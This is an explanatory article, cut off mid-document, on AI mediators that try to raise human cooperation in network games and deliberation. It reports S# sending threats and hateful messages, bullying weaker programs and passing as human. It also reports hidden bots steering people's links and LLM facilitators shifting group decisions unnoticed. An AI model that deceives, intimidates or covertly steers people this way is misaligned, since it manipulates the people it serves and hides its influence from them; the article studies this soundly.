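# Can AI mediators raise cooperation among humans without manipulating them?

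## What is an AI mediator, and what does it mean to raise cooperation?

An AI mediator is an AI system used to help people cooperate, coordinate or agree. Some are short programs that play a game alongside human players. Others are neural networks that recommend who in a group should interact with whom, or that divide a common fund. Still others use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft statements for a divided group or post messages in its chat. Researchers have tested AI mediators mostly in online experiments, where strangers play or talk in groups for small amounts of real money.

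In ordinary use, a mediator is a neutral person who helps two sides settle a dispute. Specialists in online dispute resolution call technology a "fourth party" that works alongside the mediator, according to *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (2025). The broader sense includes systems that no participant would recognise as a mediator, such as a program that plays as another group member under a made-up name.

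"Raising cooperation" is just as loose a term. It can mean getting people to contribute when they have to give something up to do so, helping people who already want the same thing coordinate their choices, or bringing people with different opinions closer together. Researchers measure these differently, and a system that is good at one may not help with the others.

### Contributing, coordinating and agreeing

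In a social dilemma, each person gains by not contributing, but everyone is better off if everyone contributes. The standard laboratory version is the public goods game. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, ran it on a network of sixteen people, each linked to some of the others, their neighbours. In each round, a player chooses either to cooperate with all their neighbours or to defect against all of them. A player who cooperates pays $0.05 per neighbour, and each neighbour receives $0.10, while a player who defects pays nothing.

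Take a smaller group of six, in which everyone has a link to everyone else and so has five neighbours:

| Situation | Pays | Receives | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates: each player | $0.25 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| One player defects: the defector | $0 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| One player defects: each of the others | $0.25 | $0.40 | $0.15 |
| One player cooperates: the cooperator | $0.25 | $0 | −$0.25 |
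| One player cooperates: each of the others | $0 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Everyone defects: each player | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A player with *k* neighbours, *m* of whom cooperate, earns 0.10*m* − 0.05*k* dollars by cooperating and 0.10*m* dollars by defecting. Whatever the neighbours do, defecting earns the player 0.05*k* dollars more in that round, which is $0.25 for a player with five neighbours. But it costs those five neighbours $0.50 in total, and if everyone defects, nobody earns anything.

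The usual measure of cooperation is the cooperation rate, the share of players who cooperate in a round. It doesn't show who loses money by cooperating. If a mediator persuades one person to cooperate among five defectors, the rate rises from zero to 17%, but that person ends up $0.25 poorer. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023), which used the same payoffs, is therefore more informative than most studies because it also reports how much money the groups accumulated and how equally the players shared it.

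In a coordination game, the players share a goal and fail only because their choices do not fit together. *Coordination on Networks* gives the example of choosing which side of the road to drive on, where a visitor from abroad gains nothing by ignoring the local rule. Players may still need to trust each other. Gächter (2017), in *Occasional errors can benefit coordination*, describes two hunters who simultaneously choose to hunt a stag or a rabbit. Either can catch a rabbit alone, but catching the stag takes two. Both would prefer the stag, but a hunter who tries for it alone gets nothing, so both may settle for rabbits.

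*Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) studies groups using a colour game. Twenty players on a network each pick one of three colours, and the group succeeds when no two neighbours match. Each player sees only the neighbours' colours. The study measures whether the group finishes within five minutes and how long it takes. A third of the all-human groups ran out of time, although every network had a solution and everyone earned more by reaching it quickly.

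People who all want the same thing can still get stuck. *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2021) identifies the smallest network where this can happen with two colours, which has six players. Two players in the middle are neighbours, and each also has two outer neighbours. Suppose both middle players are red and all four outer players are blue. The middle players clash because they share a colour. But if either turned blue, that player would clash with two outer neighbours instead of one middle one, so both stay red. The outer players have no clashes and so no reason to change. When simulated players always make the locally best choice, about 24% of games on this network end in this gridlock.

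Deliberation has no payoff table to define the right answer. In the experiments that Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, three people each divide a budget among three charities, talk for five minutes, and divide it again. Consensus means how close the group's positions are, and the study measures it by the change in Krippendorff's alpha. This statistic is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It equals 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when they agree no better than chance. When a group produces a text, researchers ask how strongly people endorse it and whether they are less divided afterwards, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* In a dispute between a buyer and a seller, *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create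 Value in Disputes* (2026) counts the points the two sides earn together and tracks how intense their emotions are.

Consensus is harder to interpret than the other two measures. Solving a colour puzzle is clearly a success, but a group can converge because its members learned something or because a quiet member gave up. People can also enjoy a discussion that brought them no closer to agreement, which is why Parisi and colleagues measure satisfaction separately. Alpha also doesn't measure what the group decided. Two groups can agree equally well on different splits of the money, so a mediator can change which charity gets paid without changing the level of consensus. Such a change is steering, even if nobody intended it.

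The first two goals are harder to separate than the payoffs suggest. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) point out in *The stability of conditional cooperation* that someone willing to contribute as long as others do will see a social dilemma as something more like a coordination game. A mediator might raise cooperation among such people just by changing what they expect of one another, without changing any payoffs.

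### Why cooperation decays

Without intervention, cooperation in social dilemmas usually starts high and then declines. In Shirado and Christakis's all-human groups, 65.1% of players cooperated in the first round and 36.4% in the thirtieth. When McKee and colleagues kept the links fixed, the rate fell to 42.8% by round 15. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) cites an average fall of 2.4 percentage points per round across 237 such games.

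The dominant explanation for declining contributions is disappointed reciprocity. In the experiments that Andreozzi and colleagues review, around half of the players were conditional cooperators, who contribute only if others do, and about 30% never contributed. The conditional cooperators also tended to give a little less than they expected from others, which is enough on its own to make contributions fall. If everyone gives 90% of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions drop to about 35% of their starting level after ten rounds, even with no committed free-riders.

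The rival explanation is that many players do not understand the game at first, contribute by mistake, and stop once they notice what it costs them. To tell the two explanations apart, Burton-Chellew and Guérin controlled what 616 participants learned after each round. Contributions fell by 3.6 percentage points per round among people who saw only their own earnings, and by 1.9 points among people who saw only what their groupmates gave. The second decline was not significantly different from the one among people who saw nothing. In a trial round with computer players, 82% contributed even though it could help nobody.

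Researchers still disagree about how much of the decline confusion explains. One team reported that almost all of its participants understood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) replied in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% of the participants in one of that team's experiments had failed a different comprehension question, even after passing the quiz. Andreozzi and colleagues' own experiment complicates the reciprocity account, because players became less willing to reciprocate over time. Of the players who began by exactly matching their partner's contribution, only 30% were still mainly doing so in the last five of ten rounds, while 77% of those who began as defectors stayed defectors.

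Evidence from outside the laboratory fits neither account well. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed 1,589 borrowing groups in Sierra Leone for up to five years. If a group failed to repay in full, all its members lost access to credit. Repayment started high in each loan cycle and then fell. It rose by about four percentage points when a new loan began and staff reminded the group of its duties, then fell faster than before. Borrowers spoke of being "tired of paying". People who had simply learned that contributing is a mistake would have had little reason to start again with each loan. But a borrower can gain by paying if the payment saves the group's credit, whereas a contributor never gains by contributing within a single round of the laboratory game. The finding therefore does not settle what happens in the laboratory. Several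 mechanisms are probably at work, in proportions that vary with the setting.

Because cooperation decays, a mediator that holds it steady is having an effect, but only a comparison with groups without the mediator can show it. The rebounds in Sierra Leone are a reason for caution about short experiments, since a fresh start and a reminder can raise cooperation briefly. The confusion account also suggests that a mediator that explained the payoffs candidly might lower cooperation in some games, because showing people their own earnings sped up the decline.

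### Four places where an AI can intervene

An AI can enter a group as a player. Such a bot usually has the same limited information as the people around it. In the colour game, bots had access only to their neighbours' colours and could change only their own. The bots in the later public goods experiment could also offer a human neighbour the chance to make or break a link with another person, and the neighbour could decline. In most sessions the researchers did not tell people that any bots were present, which made it harder for them to object to the bot itself.

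A social planner makes decisions or recommendations for a whole group. The system that McKee and colleagues built takes in all the links between players and everyone's latest choice, then recommends which links to add or cut, and the players accept or reject each recommendation. Other planners divide resources. In the experiments that Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) review in *Deep mechanism design*, players pay into a common fund, the experimenters multiply it, and the planner sets how much each player gets back. Players can pay in less next time, and after trying two sets of rules they vote for the one they prefer, but they cannot veto a particular division. Players can easily refuse a recommended change to their links, but they judge one recommendation at a time, and it is much harder for them to see the pattern that many recommendations create together.

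In the third position, the mediator is a drafter. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) introduced Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which takes in participants' written opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One model writes a batch of candidate group statements, 32 for example. A second model predicts how each participant would rank them, and the system runs a simulated election on those predictions. The participants receive the winner, or a few of the top candidates, then rank what they receive and write critiques, which the system uses to produce a revised set. They don't have to endorse any statement, but they never see the candidates eliminated in the simulated election, so they can't choose one of them.

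Finally, an AI can join a conversation as a facilitator. It reads the messages in a live discussion and adds its own. It may ask someone to clarify a point, slow down a hasty decision or, in a dispute, suggest a trade-off. It does not control links, money or the final text. People can ignore its messages or argue with them, but they cannot undo having read them or know how the discussion would have gone otherwise.

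### Which influence is acceptable?

An AI mediator is useful only if it changes what people do, which can conflict with being neutral. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026) reports a workshop in which twelve university students valued an AI mediator in their team chat for its neutrality, but also imagined future versions that would advise them and challenge their views. The more actively such a system guides a team, the harder it is to call it neutral or to say who is responsible for the result.

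A ban on all influence would rule out human mediators too, so the question is which influence is acceptable and on what terms. Good results don't show that the influence was acceptable, because a higher cooperation rate can come at the expense of one exploited person, and a consensus can favor one side. Participants' approval doesn't show it either, since Parisi and colleagues found that people reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which facilitators were shifting the group's decisions.

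Some of the people who build these systems raise the question of legitimacy. McKee and colleagues argue that communities must be able to withdraw from such a system, steer it or resist it. Tacchetti and colleagues note that social policies gain legitimacy by being transparent, which the outputs of deep neural networks often are not. Legitimacy here means whatever gives the people affected, including those who lose out, reason to accept a process or its outcome. It requires more than avoiding manipulation, meaning influence that is wrongful because of how it works on a person. For example, a planner could divide a common fund openly, without deceiving or pressuring anyone, and the players could still object that they never agreed to let it do so.

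## Do bots that play alongside people make groups cooperate more?

Some do, usually by changing the situation around the players rather than by setting a good example. In the main experiments on social dilemmas, bots that always cooperated, or that copied what their neighbours did, had little effect on people's behaviour. The more successful bots made occasional random moves in a coordination game, or offered people in a social dilemma the chance to cut links to defectors.

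### Random moves in a coordination game

Shirado and Christakis tested their first bots in 2017 on the colour game, in which twenty players must each end up with a different colour from all their neighbours. Players earned $2 for taking part and a bonus of up to $3 that shrank over time. In some groups, bots replaced three of the people. Every 1.5 seconds, roughly a human reaction time, each bot switched to the colour least common among its neighbours. Some bots also had "noise", a 10% or 30% chance at each step of picking a colour at random instead.

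Shirado and Christakis also varied the bots' positions, which made nine combinations of noise and position. They tested 20 groups for each combination and 30 all-human groups for comparison. Their supplement gives the results for every combination. The table shows the share of groups that solved the puzzle within five minutes and the median time.

| Position of the bots | No noise | 10% noise | 30% noise |
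|---|---|---|---|
| Most neighbours | 60%, 170.6 s | 85%, 103.1 s | 50%, 298.1 s |
| Fewest neighbours | 50%, 267.2 s | 65%, 159.3 s | 70%, 70.6 s |
| Random | 45%, over 300 s | 55%, 269.1 s | 50%, 297.3 s |
| No bots | 67%, 232.4 s | | |

Only one combination, bots with 10% noise in the best-connected positions, did significantly better than people alone, cutting the median time by 55.6%. Bots with 30% noise at the edge of the network had an even shorter median, but six of those 20 groups never finished, and the overall difference from the all-human groups could easily be due to chance. Across all nine combinations, groups with bots solved 106 of 180 puzzles, or 59%, which is lower than the all-human rate.

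The study made nine comparisons, so one apparent success could be luck. The main test of the successful combination gave a p-value of 0.015, while a strict correction for nine comparisons would require about 0.0056. A second analysis, which adjusted for each network's difficulty, gave 0.005. The effect is probably real, but the evidence comes from 20 groups and one setting of the bots. The effect was largest on hard networks, those with few valid colourings.

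Why would random moves help at all? Take the gridlocked six-player network described earlier, with two red players in the middle and four blue ones around them, and suppose one outer player turns red at random. This adds a clash, but the middle player next to it now has two red neighbours and only one blue, so blue has become the better choice. Once that middle player turns blue, the original clash disappears. The only clash left is with the other outer player on the same side, who can fix it by turning red. One bad move has let ordinary sensible moves finish the puzzle. (If the outer player switches back before the middle player reacts, the group stays stuck until the next random move.)

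Jones and colleagues worked out how much difference this makes among simulated players. Let *ρ* be the chance that any given player is one who sometimes moves at random. If such players can do so at any time, the probability that the six-player network stays stuck is approximately

(29/120) × (1 − *ρ*)⁶,

because a single random player anywhere is enough to free it eventually. If they move at random only when they have a clash themselves, the outer players can't help, and the exponent falls from 6 to 2. Three bots among twenty players make *ρ* equal to 0.15. At that value the first rule reduces the chance of gridlock from 24% to about 9%, and the second only to about 17%. Shirado and Christakis's bots used the first rule, which may be why so few of them had such a large effect.

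Too much randomness causes a different problem, because somebody is always disturbing an arrangement that already works. In Jones and colleagues' simulations of densely connected networks, letting players move at random at any time was a hindrance. When almost everyone could move at random, groups did better if players did so only when they clashed with a neighbour and no neighbour had just changed colour. The simulations explain the mechanism, but they don't predict the best noise level for a human group, because they had two colours and no people, and stuck patterns are larger and more complicated with three colours.

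In the human groups, the bots also changed how people played. Noiseless bots in central positions made the people around them less likely to try a locally bad colour, and clashes that nobody could resolve alone lasted longer. With 30% noise, people throughout the network became more erratic. With 10% noise, well-connected people experimented more while those at the edge settled down, and clashes that nobody could resolve alone became shorter, even between people with no bot neighbour. Shirado and Christakis compared these bots with an intervention in which three central positions kept colours taken from a known solution to the whole puzzle. That worked about equally well, with 18 of 20 groups finishing, but it requires someone to solve the puzzle in advance.

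The noisier the bots, the less satisfied players were with their neighbours' actions. Players preferred the noiseless bots to the bots with 10% noise, even though the latter got the group to a solution fastest. Choosing the bots that players liked best would therefore have made groups slower to reach a solution.

### Changing the links between people

A random move can help a group get unstuck when its members all want the same outcome. In a social dilemma, the problem is that individuals gain by defecting. Shirado and Christakis tested several ways around this in their second study, from 2020. The 1,024 participants were split into 64 groups of 16, with eight groups in each condition. They played the public goods game from the previous section for 30 rounds without knowing when it would end.

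The links could change even without bots. After each round, the software picked 5% of all pairs of people and let one person in each pair cut their link or form a new one. That person could see whether the other had cooperated in the last round and did not need the other's consent to change the link.

In most of the conditions with bots, the researchers added sixteen bots, each linked to a different person. One set always cooperated. Another played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying its neighbour's previous choice. Neither set changed the decline in cooperation much.

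Three other sets of bots also always cooperated, but each bot gave its human neighbour an extra chance to change a link. This raised the share of pairs whose link could be changed from 5% to 16%. The three sets differed only in which links they offered.

| What the bots offered | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 30 |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Making or cutting a link with a randomly chosen person | 67.2% | 68.1% |
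| Making a link to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Cutting a link to a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

The groups in the last row happened to start lowest, so some of their rise could be a return to the average. But they finished well above the average starting rate of 68.2%, and a low start by chance would not explain that further rise.

Cooperation fell by 28.7 percentage points without bots, stayed about level when bots made random offers, and rose by 19 points when bots singled out defectors. More than half of the difference between having no bots and having bots that targeted defectors therefore appeared when people simply had more chances to choose their partners. Targeting defectors accounts for the rest, including all of the increase above the starting level.

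The payoffs help explain why the kind of offer mattered so much. A cooperator with five neighbours, three of whom cooperate, receives $0.30 and pays $0.25, so she earns $0.05 a round. If she cuts a link to one defector, she earns $0.10, and three of her four remaining neighbours are cooperators. If a defector forms a new link to her instead, she earns nothing, and only half of her six neighbours cooperate. Offering defectors links to cooperators, which was meant to encourage them to change, gave them more people to exploit, and those people stopped cooperating.

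People's choices fitted this account. They were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours did, and less likely when they had more neighbours in total. Only the bots that offered to cut links to defectors helped cooperators cluster together, and cooperators came to earn more than defectors only in the groups with those bots.

Cooperating costs $0.05 per neighbour, and these bots at first reduced the number of links people had, so some of the early increase in cooperation may reflect the lower cost. By the last round, though, people had about as many links as in the groups without bots, so a lower cost can't explain the high cooperation rate at the end.

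### A single bot with a mixed strategy

Sixteen bots for sixteen people is a lot, even if each has only one link. In a second experiment, Shirado and Christakis put one bot with five links into each of eight groups, which made it about as well connected as an average person. It used what the first experiment had taught them. For each person linked to the bot, the procedure was:

1. If the person defected in the last round, the bot drops the link and connects to a randomly chosen cooperator instead.
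2. If the person cooperated but has a neighbour who defected, the bot offers the person the chance to cut that link. If there are several such neighbours, it picks one at random.
3. If the person and all of the person's neighbours cooperated, the bot offers a link to another cooperator.

Cooperation was significantly higher than in the all-human groups. At first the bot mostly changed its own links, then it began suggesting changes to other people's. Later, more than half of its interventions were offers of new links to cooperators, the same kind of offer that had done so much harm in the first experiment. This time the offers went only to people who were cooperating, in neighbourhoods without defectors, so they didn't give defectors new people to exploit. In the later rounds the bot moved to the edge of the network while cooperation continued around it.

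Shirado and Christakis credit this to the bot's ability to adapt. That seems plausible, but they did not test the three rules separately, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The bot also needed information that players did not routinely have. Players saw their own neighbours' choices, but the second and third rules depend on what the neighbours' neighbours did. A real platform would have to give a bot this information.

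### What the players knew

In the main conditions of both studies, the researchers did not tell people they were playing with bots. Players in the 2020 study also didn't know that some of the chances to change links came from bots. Shirado and Christakis tested whether hiding this was necessary, but only for the most successful set of bots in each study.

For the colour game, Shirado and Christakis recruited another 340 people and marked the three bots with a "B" on the players' screens. Groups typically took 153.4 seconds to solve the game, compared with 103.1 seconds when the bots were unmarked. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.435), and the researchers concluded that the bots had the same effect either way. But with 20 groups in each condition, the test could easily have missed a real slowdown, and a delay of about 50% would matter if it held up in a larger sample.

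In the public goods game, people in the bot-visible condition knew which neighbours were bots and which offers to change links came from them. Shirado and Christakis report that the bots remained effective. They ran this condition only for the bots that offered to cut links to defectors, so the result doesn't cover the random offers or the single bot. The effect might survive because players could see for themselves whether the other person had defected, so an offer to drop a defector was useful whoever made it.

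Neither test involved full disclosure. Players in the colour game did not learn how the bots would behave, and those in the public goods game did not learn the bots' purpose. Someone who knows that a neighbour is a bot may still not realise that it is designed to separate them from certain people.

### The cost to people who are cut off

Shirado and Christakis describe cutting links to defectors as "decentralized ostracism". Each person chooses whether to cut a link. No central authority decides who is excluded, and the bots don't enforce anything. People have always been able to avoid those who take advantage of them.

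Ostracism still costs the players money. A defector who loses a link to a cooperator loses $0.10 a round. If this happens after round five, and the cooperator would have kept cooperating, the defector is $2.50 worse off by round 30, in a game where everyone starts with $1. The cooperator saves $0.05 a round, so together the two lose $0.05 a round. Ostracism can make up for this loss only by changing behaviour, either by getting defectors to cooperate or by keeping cooperators from giving up.

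The bots also used a crude rule to assess people, based only on the last round. It treated somebody who had cooperated ten times and then retaliated against an exploitative neighbour the same as somebody who had never contributed, so it was especially hard on conditional cooperators. A person who lost a link could not contest the decision, and in the main conditions had no way to know that a program had pointed them out.

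The exclusion was not necessarily permanent. People could form new links later, the number of links rose again, and some people who had defected at first began to cooperate. But the average number of links per person can recover while a few people remain isolated, and neither that average nor the cooperation rate would show it. Anyone using such a system should at least check what happens to the worst-off members.

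Losing a link matters more outside the laboratory, where it can mean losing a friend or a place in a project. Shirado and Christakis suggest using similar bots in online collaboration or against harassment, but warn that tightly knit clusters could increase groupthink and echo chambers. *Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups* (2024) likewise cautions that a bot that brings together similar ideas could reinforce the views of a narrow circle. Members of a cooperative cluster benefit from it, but they may also work together against outsiders.

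### Bots that bargain and talk

The bots described so far followed short fixed rules and sent no messages. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) built S# (pronounced "S sharp"), a program that learns during a game and can exchange messages with its partner. It plays with one other player at a time and tries to earn a good payoff for itself, so it is more like a negotiating partner than a helper. The experiments with S# separate the effect of skilful play from the effect of communication.

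Before the game starts, S# uses the payoffs to compute a set of possible strategies. Some follow a particular compromise between the two players. Others follow a compromise but punish a partner who breaks it, and one learns the best response to whatever the partner does. S# also keeps an aspiration level, the average payoff per round that it treats as achievable. It then repeats these steps:

1. It sets aside every strategy that could not reach the aspiration level.
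2. If the partner has proposed a plan, it narrows the remaining strategies to those that fit the plan, provided there are any.
3. It chooses one of these and follows it for *m* rounds.
4. It moves the aspiration level towards *R*, the average payoff it received in those rounds. The new level is *λᵐα* + (1 − *λᵐ*)*R*, where *α* is the old level and *λ* is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how slowly the level changes.

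If S# aims too high and keeps earning less, its aspiration falls until a more modest compromise becomes acceptable.

S# punishes cheating by defecting until the partner has fewer points than they would have had without cheating. Suppose two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator earns nothing. A partner who cheats once gains 2 extra points. After one round of punishment, the partner has at most 5 + 1 = 6 points, the same as for two rounds of cooperation. After a second round, the partner has at most 7 instead of 9, so S# returns to cooperating.

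Messages make this easier to follow. At the start of each round, players can send statements from a fixed list. These messages are "cheap talk", meaning that they aren't binding and don't directly affect payoffs. S# uses them to propose a plan, threaten punishment, praise a partner who complies, and announce that it has forgiven one who did not. Its messages come from the strategy it is currently following, so it generally does what it has proposed. It gives less weight to proposals from a partner who keeps breaking them, and it can stop sending messages if the partner repeatedly ignores them.

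In the final study, 66 volunteers played three different games with each other and with S#, through an interface that hid who their partner was. Without messages, neither pairs of people nor people paired with S# cooperated often. With messages, the share of rounds in which both players cooperated doubled for both kinds of pair. A later paper, *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (2020), likewise describes S# as often failing to establish cooperation with people when it cannot communicate verbally.

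Pairs of people benefited as much from messages as people playing with S# did, so most of the gain seems to come from being able to communicate, whether the partner is a person or a bot. A mediator might achieve as much by giving people a good way to make proposals to each other. S# was better than people at keeping agreements. Two copies of S# cooperated much more than two humans, mainly because people often abandoned a successful arrangement or broke promises. Crandall and colleagues estimated that human pairs would have done nearly as well if they had done neither.

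S# sent significantly more threats and hateful messages than people did, and less praise. In simulations against weaker programs, the version without messages learned to bully them into accepting a smaller share. S# was generally honest about its next move, but the interface let it pass as human, and many participants could not tell it from a person. S# shows that a machine can establish cooperation with people, but a group looking for a neutral helper would want one with no payoff of its own.

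### Newer evidence on bots that set an example

The newer human experiments described here return to the simpler idea that a well-behaved bot might lead by example, and the results are mostly discouraging. None of these experiments repeats the link-changing design.

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put 236 people in groups of three people and one bot. In each of ten rounds, players received 100 tokens and chose how many to put in a common pot. The pot grew by half and was split equally among all four players, so each token returned only 0.375 tokens to the person who gave it. The bot contributed everything, contributed nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. With each type of bot, people gave about 40 to 50 tokens at the start and 30 to 40 by the end, and the differences between bot types were not significant.

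The likely reason is that players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell that one member was unusually generous or selfish. The statistical model could also hide an effect, because it controls for what the others gave in the previous round, which is probably the main way a bot could influence people. But the raw averages were close too. Since every group contained a bot, the experiment can't show whether having one was better than having none. Its result is consistent with the failure of the always-cooperating and tit-for-tat bots in the 2020 study, where people could see what each neighbour did.

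Generous bots are not always what a group needs. *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks* (Shirado, Hou and Jung, 2023) studied 496 people who shared resources in small networks. Bots that reciprocated fully did little to reduce inequality between people. Bots that shared nothing improved the group's welfare when they occupied one particular position, because they balanced the power some people had over others. But position alone is not a general solution. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011) had groups of 24 play on five fixed network layouts and found no significant difference in average contributions between the layouts. In the 2020 study, by contrast, the links changed in response to what people did.

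A mathematical model suggests that bots which only play the game would have to be very numerous. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems to steer*, cooperation, analyse a network where people imitate successful neighbours and a fraction of the positions belong to bots. Suppose cooperating costs *c*, gives the other player *b*, and everyone has *k* neighbours. For bots that reward cooperation and punish defection, the smallest fraction that makes cooperation more common than defection in the long run is

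(*ck*/*b* − 1) / (*k* − 1),

or zero if this is negative. With the payoffs of the 2020 experiment, *c*/*b* is one half, so for five neighbours the answer is 37.5%. In that experiment bots made up about 18% of an average person's neighbours at the start, well below the threshold. The comparison is rough, because the model has fixed links and assumes that payoffs affect imitation only weakly, but it agrees with the finding that tit-for-tat bots were not enough.

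In the model too, adding bots helps only up to a point. Even bots that give nothing can help by separating cooperators from defectors, but too many bots also separate cooperators from one another. In the simulated example, cooperation peaked when bots made up 40% to 50% of the network. Few human groups would accept that many bots, but a single bot that suggested changes to links had a large effect among sixteen people.

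Adding bots can also make people less generous. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, found that people in four-member networks gave about half a token less, out of ten, when they knew that two members were bots, although the bots repaid generosity in full. In two experiments with 4,171 participants, Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, found that people who had interacted with a bot later cooperated less with a new human partner. Tit-for-tat bots, however, promoted later cooperation, while uncooperative ones reduced it. Shirado and Christakis measured cooperation only while their bots were present, so their results don't show how people would treat the next group they joined.

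## Can an AI planner raise cooperation by changing connections or shares?

Shirado and Christakis wrote their bots' rules by hand. A social planner can instead learn its rule by trial and error, using information about the whole group. In experiments by teams at Google DeepMind, learned planners raised cooperation in one game and players' earnings in another, and did better than the simple rules the researchers first compared them with. The researchers then wrote short formulas that imitated these two planners and worked about as well.

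### Training on simulated players

Training a planner usually takes four steps:

1. Groups of people play the game under simple rules, and the researchers record every choice.
2. The researchers fit a model to these records that predicts what a person will do next. Copies of this model become the simulated players.
3. A neural network acts as the planner in a huge number of games with the simulated players. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network so that it more often makes the choices that led to a high score.
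4. New groups of people play, some with the finished planner and some with a simpler rule for comparison.

Simulated players are useful because they can "generate limitless data" (DeepMind, 2022). McKee and colleagues trained each version of their planner for up to 50 million rounds. Their human participants took about 26 minutes to complete a 15-round study, so the same training with one human group at a time would have taken more than 150 years.

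A simulated player can be very simple. In McKee and colleagues' training, after the first round, simulated player *i* cooperated with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(*β*₀ + *β*₁*s* + *β*₂*n* + *β*₃*r* + *θᵢ*))),

where *s* is the player's number of neighbours, *n* is how many of them are cooperating, and *r* is the share who are. The term *θᵢ* is a fixed disposition that makes some players more generous than others. The researchers estimated the other parameters from human games. They also estimated how likely people were to accept a suggestion to make or break a link, depending on whether the other person had cooperated.

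The main weakness of this method is that people may behave differently under a new planner than they did in the recorded games. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a paradox, because researchers need a good model of people to train the planner, but need the planner to find out how people respond to it. *HCMD-zero* (2022) addresses this by alternating between training a planner on simulated players and testing it with people. The first simulated players imitate people who played under a random rule. Each new planner is then tested with new people, whose choices are used to improve the next set of simulated players. Tacchetti and colleagues report that about seven cycles produced a planner more popular than strong rules designed by researchers.

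An AI planner built without any human data can produce strange results. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the AI Economist, which taxed simulated workers who sought only their own gain. It set marginal tax rates above 50% for everyone and up to 80% for those on lower incomes.

### Changing who plays with whom

McKee and colleagues used the same payoffs as Shirado and Christakis, again in groups of 16, but for 15 rounds. The main comparison involved 768 people in 48 groups. In the static condition, the links never changed. In the random condition, the planner recommended changing 30% of all possible links each round. The "cooperative clustering" planner followed a fixed rule based on Shirado and Christakis's approach. It recommended separating defectors from cooperators, then linking cooperators to each other, and added a few random changes. Cooperation started at an average of 69.5% across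 all conditions.

| Planner | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None (static network) | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 13 | 57.0% |
| Cooperative clustering | 11 | 61.2% |
| Learned planner | 13 | 77.7% |

Only the learned planner made cooperation rise during the game. Its groups also earned a lot of money and shared it fairly equally.

The learned planner almost always recommended linking two cooperators and cutting links between two defectors. In the first four rounds, the average defector received 1.4 recommendations per round to link to a cooperator. In the last four, this fell to 0.9, and the planner more often recommended cutting links between cooperators and defectors. The groups ended up with a well-connected core that was 96.7% cooperators and a periphery that was 61.2% defectors. A typical defector had only a few neighbours, nearly all of whom cooperated.

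This is surprising after the previous section, where cooperation fell to 31.7% when bots offered people links to cooperators. But the learned planner also kept defectors apart and gave them few neighbours, which makes it cheaper for them to start cooperating. At $0.05 per neighbour, cooperating costs a player with four neighbours $0.20 a round and a player with ten $0.50. Having few neighbours, most of them cooperative, also made people more likely to cooperate in Shirado and Christakis's experiment.

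Defectors' average payoff still never fell below that of cooperators in the experiment. For example, a defector with four cooperating neighbours earns $0.40 a round, while a cooperator with ten neighbours, eight of whom cooperate, earns $0.30. McKee and colleagues suggest that a sense of fairness and a wish to conform kept people cooperating, but they did not test this. The strategy is less harsh on defectors than ostracism, but it leaves cooperators paying to support neighbours who give nothing back.

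The experiment doesn't show that encouragement beats ostracism in general. In studies with the same payoffs and number of people, cooperation finished at 61.2% with the clustering planner and at 79.4% with Shirado and Christakis's bots that offered to cut links to defectors. The studies differed in length and in how links could change, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a better version of ostracism might have come closer to the learned planner.

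To check whether they had understood the neural network planner, McKee and colleagues wrote a simple "encouragement" planner that used only the two players' latest choices and the round number. When a cooperator and a defector were linked, for instance, it recommended cutting the link with a probability of 4.8% in the first round and 72.2% in the last. In 14 new groups, cooperation rose about as much as it had with the neural network. The network may also have used other strategies, but they weren't necessary for this result.

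The learned planner's groups had many more links than the others, which could have been the reason it succeeded. McKee and colleagues therefore tested a planner that produced a similar number of links but ignored who had cooperated, and another that created as many links as possible. Cooperation fell under both, and faster under the second. These tests also help address the possibility that later recruits were more cooperative. The baseline groups supplied the data for the simulated players, so they must have played before the learned planner's groups, whose recruits might have been more cooperative for unrelated reasons. But the two follow-up planners also had later recruits, and their groups did not sustain cooperation.

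People could refuse any of the planner's recommendations. McKee and colleagues treat these decisions as a "revealed preference", meaning that people's choices show what they want. The choices are reasonable evidence of what someone wanted for a single link, but not of whether they approved of the planner's strategy as a whole. The main article reports no ratings of the planner by participants. McKee and colleagues suggest that in future a language model could explain the planner's policy to the group.

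### Dividing a common pool

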